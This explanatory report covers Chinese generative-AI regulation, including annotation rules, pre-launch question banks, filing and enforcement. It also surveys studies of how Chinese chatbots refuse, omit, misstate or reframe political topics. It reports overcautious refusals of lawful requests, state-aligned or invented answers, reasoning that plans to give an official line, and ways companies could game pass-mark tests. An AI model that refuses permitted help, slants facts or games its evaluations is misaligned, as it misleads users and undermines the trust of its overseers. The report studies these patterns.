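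Retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up documents and answers from them, needs the least text of all. One approved article can shape the answer to a question about yesterday's news, which is too recent to be in any model's training data. On 3 December 2026, People's Daily Online launched a service called People's Source (人民信源) with a speech titled *把权威信源,注入每一次“AI的回答”* (2026), or "Put authoritative sources into every 'AI answer'". Text that a chatbot looks up is not training data, so the service has no effect on a copy of the model that someone downloads and runs without it.

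None of these methods removes what a model has learned from other sources, although fine-tuning can teach it not to repeat that material. A model would avoid learning unapproved material only if it were trained entirely on approved text. Corpus 4.0 contains less than half as much text as BAAI used to train its half-billion-parameter test models, which did only slightly better than guessing on Chinese exams.

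## Labelling, pre-launch tests and enforcement

A pre-trained model has usually learned some things that Chinese officials don't want it to repeat, because no developer can build a capable chatbot from approved text alone. Companies deal with much of this in fine-tuning, when they train the model on prepared examples of acceptable answers. They also test it with thousands of questions before launch.

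### Functional and safety labelling

The 2025 standard calls preparing these examples "data annotation." *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the English version from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the work into functional and safety annotation. A functional annotator might write a sample summary of a contract, while a safety annotator might pair a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal, or a question about Taiwan's status with an answer the company considers acceptable.

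The written rules for functional annotation must apply the four qualities in Article 7(4) to the company's field. For a legal chatbot, a company might tell annotators to cite the statute currently in force and to include questions from both tenants and landlords. The rules for safety annotation must cover the main risks in Appendix A and "should" cover all 31. Assessors treat full coverage as optional, so a company could leave out trade secrets and still pass. On paper it could also leave out harm to the national image, but that would be risky.

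Reviewers only have to sample each batch of functional data, but at least one reviewer must approve each item of safety data, and the reviewer can't be the person who annotated it. Software may annotate the data, but assessors look for a record that a human reviewed each safety example.

Under the standard, safety data is checked more closely than any other training text. Developers only sample their pre-training data, but a safety dataset is small enough to read in full. One person spending a minute on each of 50,000 examples would need about 830 hours, or roughly five months of work. A company that wants precise control over what its model says about Taiwan is therefore much more likely to get it through safety data than through a web crawl.

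Annotators must take a training course and pass an assessment before they start. The course covers the relevant laws, the company's annotation rules and ways to check content for safety. But the standard contains no sample answers, so each company has to decide what counts as an acceptable answer about Taiwan and teach that to its staff. Companies should also store safety examples separately from other data, presumably because many of them contain the kind of material that the filters are meant to remove.

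### The three question banks

The company then builds three banks of test questions, which it should update at least once a month. The banks have to cover every language and medium the service supports.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Required coverage | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 2,000 | 50 questions for each of the 17 core-values and discrimination risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent of answers clean |
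| Must refuse | 500 | 20 questions for each of the same 17 risks | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Must answer | 500 | 20 questions on each of 13 subjects | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

An answer is clean if it contains none of the 31 risks. In the general test, people check one sample of answers and software checks another, and at least 90 percent of the answers in each sample must be clean. This requirement is in the main text of the standard, while the question bank sizes and the two refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods.

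The general test is lenient on politics. A bank of 2,000 questions can include as few as 150 on subversion, national security and image, and separatism. If a model gave banned answers to all 150 and clean answers to everything else, it would have about 75 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. The limit is 100, so the model would almost certainly pass. A regulator would be very unlikely to approve such a chatbot, which suggests that officials don't rely on the score alone.

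The 90 percent pass mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's output before any other processing. A company therefore can't easily pass by adding a word filter to a model that gives bad answers. It has to train the model itself to meet the political criteria. The definition may also explain why the pass mark is lower than the one for training data, since a filter can catch some of the remaining bad answers once the service is running.

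The standard suggests improving a model's score by collecting questions that provoke risky answers, using them to adjust the model and then testing it again. It does not require companies to keep these questions out of the final test, so a model could score well partly because it was adjusted using them.

### Why a model can't pass by staying silent

A model that refused every question would get full marks on the general test, because a refusal contains no banned content, and on the questions it must refuse. It would completely fail the must-answer test.

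Nine of the 13 must-answer subjects concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. The others are gender, age, occupation and health. At least 80 questions in a 500-question bank, or 16 percent, cover the political system, image, history and martyrs, so a model that refused every question on those four subjects would exceed the 5 percent limit.

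Suppose a question concerns the five soldiers in the court case that Ge Chen cites. The must-answer test only counts refusals, so a refusal would count towards the 5 percent limit. The general test can include similar questions, and it also assesses the content of the answers. If the model explains the blogger's doubts about the official account of the soldiers' deaths, a reviewer might decide that the answer harms the national image or defames the soldiers' honour, which are both listed risks. The safe choice is therefore to give the official account.

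A company that wants to pass all three tests therefore has good reason to teach its model approved answers on sensitive subjects. This matters less for ordinary questions, such as the length of the Yangtze, where any correct answer will do. A vague answer might also pass, because the standard doesn't define a refusal. Still, the ready-made favourable answers that Naseh and colleagues found in DeepSeek's R1 are consistent with that incentive.

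The incentive reverses for specialised models. A general chatbot has to discuss heroic martyrs, but the maker of a car-repair chatbot can leave them out of the must-answer bank if it puts them in the must-refuse bank.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, notes that the must-answer questions are not public and that the companies most likely write them. A model can therefore refuse fewer than 5 percent of the test questions while still refusing many harmless questions on topics close to the sensitive ones. For example, all 20 history questions in the test could be about the Tang dynasty. A company could also expand the bank to 2,000 must-answer questions, so that the 80 on the four political subjects made up only 4 percent, and a model that refused all 80 would usually pass.

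### From application to filing number

A company with good test results still can't launch a public chatbot until it has completed filing. The process works roughly like this:

1. The company prepares its keyword library and question banks and carries out a safety assessment.
2. It applies through the local office of the cyberspace regulator.
3. If the product simply calls a model that already has a filing, the local office registers the product and the process ends there. Otherwise, the service needs a filing with the national CAC.
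4. The CAC announces the new filings in a public notice.
5. The company displays the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

A chatbot company may also have to file its algorithm. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), rules in force since January 2023 require this of services that generate text or other synthetic media and can influence public opinion.

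The latest count, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services that had completed filing by 31 October 2026. Local offices had registered another 955 applications or functions that use filed models. In September and October, 133 services completed filing, including three that run on mobile phones and one human-like companion service, a type covered by the rules that took effect in July.

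The number of filings is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026. Many companies get through, but these figures don't show how hard it is, because the CAC's notice doesn't include the number of applications that officials rejected or companies abandoned.

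The political criteria can also change after filing. The standard requires companies to employ monitoring staff, whose duties include keeping up with national policy, and to fix safety problems promptly through further fine-tuning or other training. Companies must also check what users type and take measures, such as suspending service, against those who repeatedly enter banned content. For a model that runs on a phone, the company sends new keywords to the phone whenever it is online.

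After an important update to the model, the company repeats its safety assessment in-house. If it releases updates often, its own staff therefore do much of the checking.

### The 2026 campaign

The CAC began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that officials would examine whether large models were registered, how content was reviewed and whether training datasets were secure. This was the second consecutive year with such a campaign, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026).

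China's four-month crackdown on AI applications dealt with training data mainly in its first phase. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists unsafe training data practices and data poisoning among that phase's targets, alongside missing filings and weak security reviews. The second phase concentrated on how people use AI, such as to spread false information or impersonate others.

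The results are large, but they mostly concern other things:

| Result | First phase, reported in July | Second phase, reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and similar products dealt with | Over 14,000, including AI agents | Over 2,400 |
| Open-source datasets taken down | 9 | None reported |

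The often-quoted figure of 5.61 million therefore appears to cover only the second phase. It also refers to unlawful or rule-breaking content online, and the CAC did not describe any of it as training data.

The nine datasets are the clearest case of officials acting against training material. The CAC's statement on the first phase doesn't name them or explain what was wrong with them, so they could have contained political content, stolen personal information or poisoned examples. According to the same statement, regulators in Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, organised corrections covering the safety of training text. DeepSeek added software that looks for abnormal data during collection and pre-processing to stop hidden manipulation by malicious samples, which sounds like a defence against poisoning rather than a political filter.

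Xinhua reported in English in September that the companies behind Doubao and three other chatbots had "tightened review" of training content, which implies a change. The CAC's Chinese statement on the second phase uses a phrase closer to "strictly controlling" the review of raw training text (严把原始语料内容审核关). The CAC could be describing a new measure or praising the companies for an existing one.

The September statement also describes seven types of violation, with examples. Six involve social media accounts, including some that used AI to rewrite classic novels, fake disaster scenes or show pregnant children. The seventh covers AI agents with sexual or otherwise harmful content, whose operators faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure if they refused to fix it. None of the examples involves a penalty for the content of a developer's training data.

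App stores may be a more effective check than fines. During the first phase, Huawei added a special review of generative AI filings to its store. A company without a filing number could then lose access to many customers even if no official opened a case against it.

CSET doubts whether the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, but its examples of added detail are procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data without permission, rather than political filters. The doubt seems justified for both kinds of measure. Nobody can trace the copyright of every page in a web crawl, and an assessor who samples 4,000 items can't establish that a developer removed every account of a banned event. Officials can enforce the political rules on outputs much more easily, because they can open the chatbot and ask it a question.

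### The case that companies remove too much

The Chinese rules use vague terms, and officials have wide discretion in applying them, so a company can't know in advance whether an official will think an article harms the national image. The company may have trouble with its filing if it keeps an article that an official objects to, but nobody is likely to notice if it deletes a harmless one. The safest policy is therefore to delete anything doubtful, and the company ends up removing more than the rules require.

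A company has a strong reason to delete a page that an official might object to, but a much weaker one if officials check only a small random sample. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the company thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that an official who saw a certain page would object, and that an objection would cost it 10 million yuan in delays. If an official were certain to see the page, the expected cost of keeping it would be 10,000 yuan, far more than one web page is worth for training a model. But in a dataset of a billion pages, a given page has about a four in a million chance of being in a random sample of 4,000. That reduces the expected cost to 0.04 yuan, so deleting the page may not be worth the effort.

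Officials can see a chatbot's answers much more easily than its training data. The pressure to be overcautious should therefore be strongest in safety annotation and output filters, and weaker in pre-training, where competition also gives companies a reason to keep useful text. Companies may still use crude filters on pre-training data, but partly to save money.

One reply to the argument is that the standards contain fixed numbers, so a company can measure its own performance and stop when it passes. It doesn't have to remove every doubtful page to get a dataset to 96 percent clean. But reviewers still have to decide which pages count as clean, and the numbers don't clarify what "harming the national image" means. A cautious reviewer could therefore score the same dataset much lower than a lenient one would.

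The must-answer test is a better reply because it directly penalises excessive caution. A company that trained its model to avoid Chinese history altogether would risk failing. However, the test only limits refusals. A company can delete every critical account of an event from its training data, teach the model the official version and still pass easily. Companies probably also control the questions, which weakens the limit further.

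The state also wants Chinese models to succeed. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total, as an achievement. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's regulators now give companies one-on-one guidance through the filing process. A company that can ask an official what is acceptable has less need to guess, although the official might advise it to remove more material.

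Early tests of Chinese chatbots gave mixed evidence on how much political controls limit their answers. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu compared versions of four companies' models in early 2024 and concluded that China had found a "functional balance" between controlling content and keeping answers good. All four companies' models could criticise China's semiconductor policy, including the way it distorts markets, which suggests that developers had not removed everything unflattering about the government from the training data. But DeepSeek's website, both versions of Baichuan's model and one version of Alibaba's refused a fairly mild request to write an imaginary speech by Donald Trump about China.

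More recent evidence suggests that overcautious models can repeat official language instead of staying silent. In CEIAS's April 2026 experiment, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave Beijing's positions in place of much of the answer in about a third of its responses on sensitive topics, even when the question was about another country. When asked how Australia views the international order, it soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Neither the Interim Measures nor the 2025 standard requires a model to do this.

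The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM did this much less often in English under the same rules. CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, and some of those hosts may have added their own instructions.

The argument is therefore convincing for outputs, at least for some companies, but much less certain for training data, where it depends on which rules count as requirements. The Interim Measures ban political content only in outputs, so any political filtering of training data goes beyond the binding regulation. Under the 2025 standard, filtering is excessive only when it removes pages that contain none of the listed risks. Finding out how often that happens would require reading a sample of the pages that developers delete, but the standard's assessors sample only the data that remains.

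## How Chinese models answer political questions

Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese writer who called for an end to one-party rule, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison for inciting subversion. A chatbot can keep these facts from a user in several ways, and each needs its own kind of test:

| Outcome | Possible answer to "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" | How researchers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Sorry, I can't answer that. | Search for apologies and blank replies |
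| Omission | He was a literary critic who taught in Beijing. | Check for facts that a full answer needs |
| False statement | He was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. | Compare the answer with the record |
| Approved account | A Chinese court sentenced him for breaking Chinese law. | Judge whose version of events the answer supports |

A Chinese model actually called him a Japanese scientist, but the other answers are made-up examples. The outcomes can overlap, since an approved account usually leaves something out and often gets facts wrong, although the one in the table contains no false statements.

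### Refusals in models from 2023 and early 2025

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They chose topics that the Chinese government is known to restrict: events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked one by one. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, because a model's answers vary. When they asked in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

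| Model | Share of answers that were refusals |
|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60 percent |
| DeepSeek | 36 percent |
| Baidu's Ernie Bot | 32 percent |
| ChatGLM | 10 percent |
| Five American models | 0 to 2.8 percent |

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. Baichuan's averaged only 172 characters.

Pan and Xu measured accuracy by counting answers that failed to convey the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to mention her profession and her arrest. The share of "completely inaccurate" answers was about 8 percent for Baichuan and ChatGLM, 22 percent for DeepSeek, and 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. Refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate, or Baichuan's figure would be at least 60 percent. A model can therefore look accurate by this measure if it refuses often. If the percentages are shares of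 all responses, including refusals, then about 21 percent of the answers Baichuan gave were completely inaccurate, as were about 34 percent of DeepSeek's.

Inaccurate answers can dispute facts or omit them. One model's answer disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, on the grounds that no official information described him as one. Another model's answer said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" but omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Some false answers may be unrelated to censorship, since models also produce false claims about people who are rarely mentioned in their training data.

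Thirty of the 145 questions were less sensitive, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these. Pan and Xu take this as evidence that weaker technology or different customers can't fully explain the refusals. The inference is reasonable, but the 30 questions exclude dissidents and repression and cover subjects the state lets people discuss, often with an official version available. A model can answer with the official version, and that would count as a normal answer rather than a refusal.

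The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. For example, ChatGLM's low refusal rate could be due to its academic origins or to the tested version's release before the Interim Measures took effect.

The results are also old for this field. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the DeepSeek model from early 2025. Companies have since changed their data as well as their models. According to a 2025 CAC report quoted by Pan and Xu, Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. Baichuan's 60 percent therefore isn't a good guide to how Chinese chatbots answer today.

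### Answers that leave out part of the reasoning

DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two to look for omissions. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, each covered by at least one article that Chinese authorities had censored. The researchers then checked whether words from each topic appeared in the reasoning and in the final answer.

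R1's service returned an error message or a blank reply for only 12 topics (1.9 percent). For another 72 (about 11 percent), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the blockage of the Suez Canal.

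Word matching is a rough way to measure omission. An answer that described a protest in different words would count as evasive, while one that named the protest but gave only the police's version would pass. A plain apology would also fall among the 72, because it contains none of the topic's words. This partly explains why the 1.9 percent is so far below the 36 percent that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, since they counted apologies as refusals. They also asked factual questions instead of requesting comments on social issues.

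Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had it write the final answer. V3's answers more often included words such as "transparency", "facts" and "government", while R1's more often included "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the People's Daily. This evidence is weaker, because two models can write differently for reasons unrelated to politics. The words most often missing from R1's answers also included "dimension" and "core", which sound more like V3's style than forbidden subjects.

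A model's reasoning isn't always franker than its answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports that R1's reasoning about Taiwan included the statement "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". If a model plans in its reasoning to give the official position and then gives it, comparing the reasoning with the answer will reveal no omission.

### Official accounts in place of refusals

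In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine fairly small models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the protests of 1989. Most prompts asked for a description of a picture, while some named the subject in text. Two AI models gave each of the 21,708 answers separate scores for refusal, missing or incorrect facts, and "state-aligned framing", meaning that the answer promotes the government's version of the subject.

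One answer described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a military parade that conveyed national pride. Another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. Such answers contain no apology, so a search for typical refusal phrases found only 4.6 percent of the answers with official framing.

Yang and colleagues compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Refusals | Official framing | Median length of answers |
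|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0 percent | 4.8 percent | 203 characters |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 percent | 7.2 percent | 328 characters |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 percent | 21.4 percent | 893 characters |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 percent | 33.0 percent | 806 characters |

Refusals fell overall but rose again in the newest model, while official framing increased with every generation. Pre-launch tests that penalise refusals could encourage this change, but the study did not examine why it happened.

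Longer answers may account for some of the increase, because they have more room for an official phrase. They can't easily account for all of it, since the newest model's answers were slightly shorter than its predecessor's but contained much more official framing. Another possible cause is that newer models recognise the subjects of more images. A model that doesn't recognise the 1989 photograph of a man blocking tanks will just describe a man and some tanks, and Yang and colleagues found that official framing depended on recognising the subject.

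The evidence for this trend also comes from small models made by one company. Pan and Xu's results suggest the opposite for an earlier period, because the Chinese models released after the 2023 regulation refused more often than ChatGLM, which was released before it. Approved accounts have probably become more common in at least one important family of models. None of these studies tracks omissions or false statements across model generations well enough to show whether these are also becoming more common.

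The image study also shows why researchers shouldn't treat every omission as censorship. About 83 percent of the Chinese models' answers left out an expected fact or got one wrong, compared with about 89 percent for the two non-Chinese models. Many of these answers described a picture without giving its historical background. False statements were more closely linked to politics. Among answers that failed the factual check, 57 percent of those with official framing invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13 percent of the others.

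The amount of official framing is hard to measure. Three human experts checked 200 answers, and the main AI judge had found only 44 percent of the cases that a majority of the experts identified. About 86 percent of the cases it flagged were correct. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the true rate was roughly twice the reported one. But the experts often disagreed about framing, and so did the AI judges. One judge found 3.2 times as much official framing in the Chinese models' answers as in the other models' answers, while the other judge found 1.6 times as much. With only two non-Chinese models for comparison, the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant.

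### Taiwan, other countries and the American tests

Larger models also give fluent official accounts. CEIAS asked four of them the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. In 551 of the English answers, Chinese content displaced much or nearly all of the answer, and about 68 percent of these barely addressed the country. DeepSeek V3.2 inserted official positions in about a quarter of its answers on sensitive topics, somewhat less often than Kimi.

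Qwen 3.5 did this much less on most foreign subjects, but on Taiwan it failed CEIAS's test 97.5 percent of the time. Asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. The smaller Qwen 3.5 in the image study had the highest rate of official framing. The results are compatible if Qwen gives official accounts of China's own disputes but seldom extends them to other countries' politics. However, the two studies tested models of very different sizes, and CEIAS asked each question only once per language and used an AI model, Claude, to score the answers.

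Ko tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in February 2026, with ten questions in English and in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. All six Chinese models did poorly:

| Model | Chinese questions passed | English questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
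| Qwen3 Max | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so a neutral answer that called Taiwan's status disputed could fail. France's Mistral Large 3 passed only four questions in Chinese and three in English, and Mistral probably did not train it to satisfy Chinese officials. A low score therefore shows that a model's answers depart from Ko's position, which does not necessarily mean they repeat Beijing's.

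Ko suggests that DeepSeek Chat's lower score in English reflects deliberate propaganda for foreigners, but the evidence is thin. The difference, which Ko reports as statistically significant (p = 0.046), depends on just four questions. An exact calculation, which suits such a small sample better, gives p = 0.125. The use of traditional characters may also have led the model to draw on text from Taiwan, raising its Chinese score. In the larger tests, DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern, giving more official answers in Chinese than in English.

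The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that, in its tests, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed these narratives at rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

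In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Because the question sets differ, the gap between DeepSeek's 12 percent and Kimi's 26 percent doesn't show that agreement increased. CAISI calls the score a measure of censorship, but it counts agreement with talking points, so a model that refused every question would presumably score close to zero.

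CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and on GLM-5.2 in July give no score for political answers. The July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards against misuse. The official American figures on political answers are therefore for models that their developers have since replaced.

### Refusals to help with political activity

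Newer Chinese models still refuse a great deal when a user wants help with political activity. Liu and colleagues gave ten models requests for lawful, peaceful tasks such as writing a political statement or organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government:

| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models refused | Four American models refused |
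|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1 percent | 22.9 percent |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0 percent | 0.0 percent |
| A fictional country | 28.5 percent | 0.3 percent |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. It withheld that advice for the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused about 60 percent of requests to mobilise other people and 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even for activity that supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 24 to 54 percent when the request involved mobilising others. This pattern resembles the priorities of China's internet censors, who have often tolerated criticism while suppressing attempts to organise.

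The models were less selective than this pattern suggests. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to label such criticism, three of the four correctly classified it as non-mobilising about 95 percent of the time, so lack of understanding doesn't explain the refusals.

A high refusal rate alone does not prove Chinese censorship, because the American models also refused more when a request concerned China. Liu and colleagues separately compared political requests with other harmful ones. The Chinese models' extra refusals of political requests were not statistically significant, and they disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. The comparison between settings is more convincing because each model answers the same request with only the names changed.

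Chinese models can also refuse questions that have no political purpose. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest the reason may have been nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

### The language of the question

Most of the tests found more official content in answers to Chinese questions:

| Test | What it measured | English | Chinese |
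|---|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic on DeepSeek V3.1 | Misleading Party narratives | 5 percent | 12 percent |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreement with Party talking points | 7 percent | 26 percent |
| CEIAS, four models, ten most affected topics | China's positions displacing the answer | 24 percent | 59 percent |
| Yang and colleagues, seven Chinese models | Official framing | 7.1 percent | 18.7 percent |
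| Yang and colleagues, same models | Refusals | 5.2 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Liu and colleagues, four Chinese models | Deflection | 2 percent | 23 percent |

In the image study, the Chinese models refused slightly less often in Chinese, but their answers contained more official framing. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models seem more open in Chinese when they were less so.

Deflection, where a model avoids a request without openly refusing, causes a similar problem. The model might send the user to official channels or give heavily qualified help. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Chinese models mostly refused outright in English but deflected far more often in Chinese. The gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the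 gap in Chinese, but not to the English level. Questions in Chinese may also make the models more cautious about foreign politics, which would fit CEIAS's results.

The language of the question affects some models more than others. Across the topics in the CEIAS row, Zhipu's GLM-5 went from 8 percent in English to 62 percent in Chinese, while Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14 percent in both. Testing only in English could therefore give a fair picture of Qwen but a very misleading one of GLM.

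Western models also show a language effect. The two non-Chinese models in the image study gave official framing in 1.6 percent of answers in English and 6.4 percent in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese. Some researchers trace this pattern to training text.

### Apps, company interfaces and downloaded weights

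The same model can give different answers depending on how a user accesses it. A company's app can add hidden instructions and filters. Developers of other software usually connect through an API, which can have its own filters. Downloaded weights come without any of these additions.

Researchers have used all of these routes:

| Tests | Route to the models | What could change the answers besides the model |
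|---|---|---|
| *Controlling information in the age of AI* | User accounts on three Chinese chatbots | The company's instructions and filters |
| Qiu and colleagues | DeepSeek's API | The company's filters |
| CEIAS and Ko | OpenRouter | The hosts' instructions and filters |
| Yang and colleagues | Downloaded weights | The researchers' own settings |

The tests through user accounts included three chatbots from Baidu and Alibaba, all of which kept strictly to official narratives. The testers set their accounts' location to New York and the language to simplified Chinese, so strict control in these products doesn't depend on the account's location being set to China.

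When Pan and Xu tried chatbot apps by hand, they found controls on individual answers, whole conversations and user accounts. Ernie Bot sometimes suggested a change of topic and then erased the previous conversation. Their main results came through APIs and don't cover these app controls. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer can't erase their conversations, and there is no company account to suspend.

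Filters on an API are sometimes easy to recognise. DeepSeek's API rejected four of the 646 topics in the 2025 audit with the message "Content Exists Risk". Qwen3 Max returned errors when Ko asked whether Taiwan is a country and when its National Day is. Ko attributes these errors to a filter on the server. Liu and colleagues counted such blocks as refusals, so their figure of 86 percent may include both refusals by models and blocks by filters.

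CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It warned that the developers' APIs could produce different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. The same caution applies to political questions. If an app refuses a question that the downloaded model answers, and both use the same version and settings, the refusal probably comes from a filter or hidden instruction. If both give the same official account, the account probably comes from the weights.

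None of these studies put the same questions to an app and to a downloaded copy of the same model. The 2025 audit of R1 and the earlier tests of its downloaded weights can't be compared directly, because they used different questions, languages and definitions. Still, Naseh and colleagues' results for the downloaded R1 show that running a model privately doesn't remove all political control.

Downloading a model may make political control harder to notice. The user no longer sees filter errors or disappearing answers, but the model can still give official framing. A downloaded Qwen model, running without any company filter, did so in 33 percent of its answers.

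## How much of the effect comes from training data

A downloaded model that gives the official account of Xinjiang must have learned it in training, but that could have happened in several ways. Censors may have altered the web before the developer collected data from it. The developer may have filtered out pages, or taught the model official answers during fine-tuning.

China's data rules cover filtering and fine-tuning examples, which the standards also count as training data. They don't cover earlier censorship of the web, which affects anyone who trains a model on Chinese web pages, including companies in California.

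### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Models affected | Facts about banned events | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship before collection | Any model trained on much Chinese web text | Scarce in Chinese sources, available in others | A slant that is stronger in Chinese |
| Filtering by the developer | Models from companies with political filters | Missing from the model if the filter works | Ignorance or invented answers |
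| Fine-tuning or output blocking | Models and services with added political controls | Still in the model | Refusals and ready-made official answers |

Testing a base model, which has only been through pre-training, helps to tell these causes apart. If a slant comes from the web or from a filter on the training data, the base model should already have it. If it comes from fine-tuning, it should appear only in the finished chatbot. Output blocking disappears when somebody runs the model from downloaded weights.

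The effects of a company's data filtering can be hard to distinguish from those of web censorship. Filtering only the Chinese text would produce a model with less knowledge in Chinese, much as censorship of the web would.

### Two encyclopedias

The idea that censorship could reach AI through its training text predates ChatGPT. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the search company Baidu. In 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which made it attractive to developers. But the site reviews edits before publication, and on sensitive pages it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", they got an error message.

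Yang and Roberts studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Another team had already run the same algorithm on each encyclopedia, so Yang and Roberts could check whether a word such as "democracy" was closer to "stability" or to "chaos" in each set of embeddings. The two sets differed significantly on democracy, freedom, collective action and Chinese historical events.

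The researchers then built programs to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative. The programs were trained on the same labelled headlines and differed only in their embeddings, but they gave different ratings to headlines about elections, the Communist Party and political figures.

Nobody had fine-tuned these programs to be political, so the difference must have come from the encyclopedias. Censorship may not explain all of it, because the two sites have different writers, who would probably describe democracy somewhat differently even if they could all write freely.

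### State media in the Chinese web

Waight and colleagues extended the idea to large language models in six studies published together in *Nature*. They first searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open dataset made from Common Crawl, for text that matched state-coordinated media. They compared these documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

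Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. The rate was higher for political subjects, between 3.28 and 23.98 percent depending on the keyword, and was highest for full meetings of the Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who blocked every official domain would still collect most of this text from other sites.

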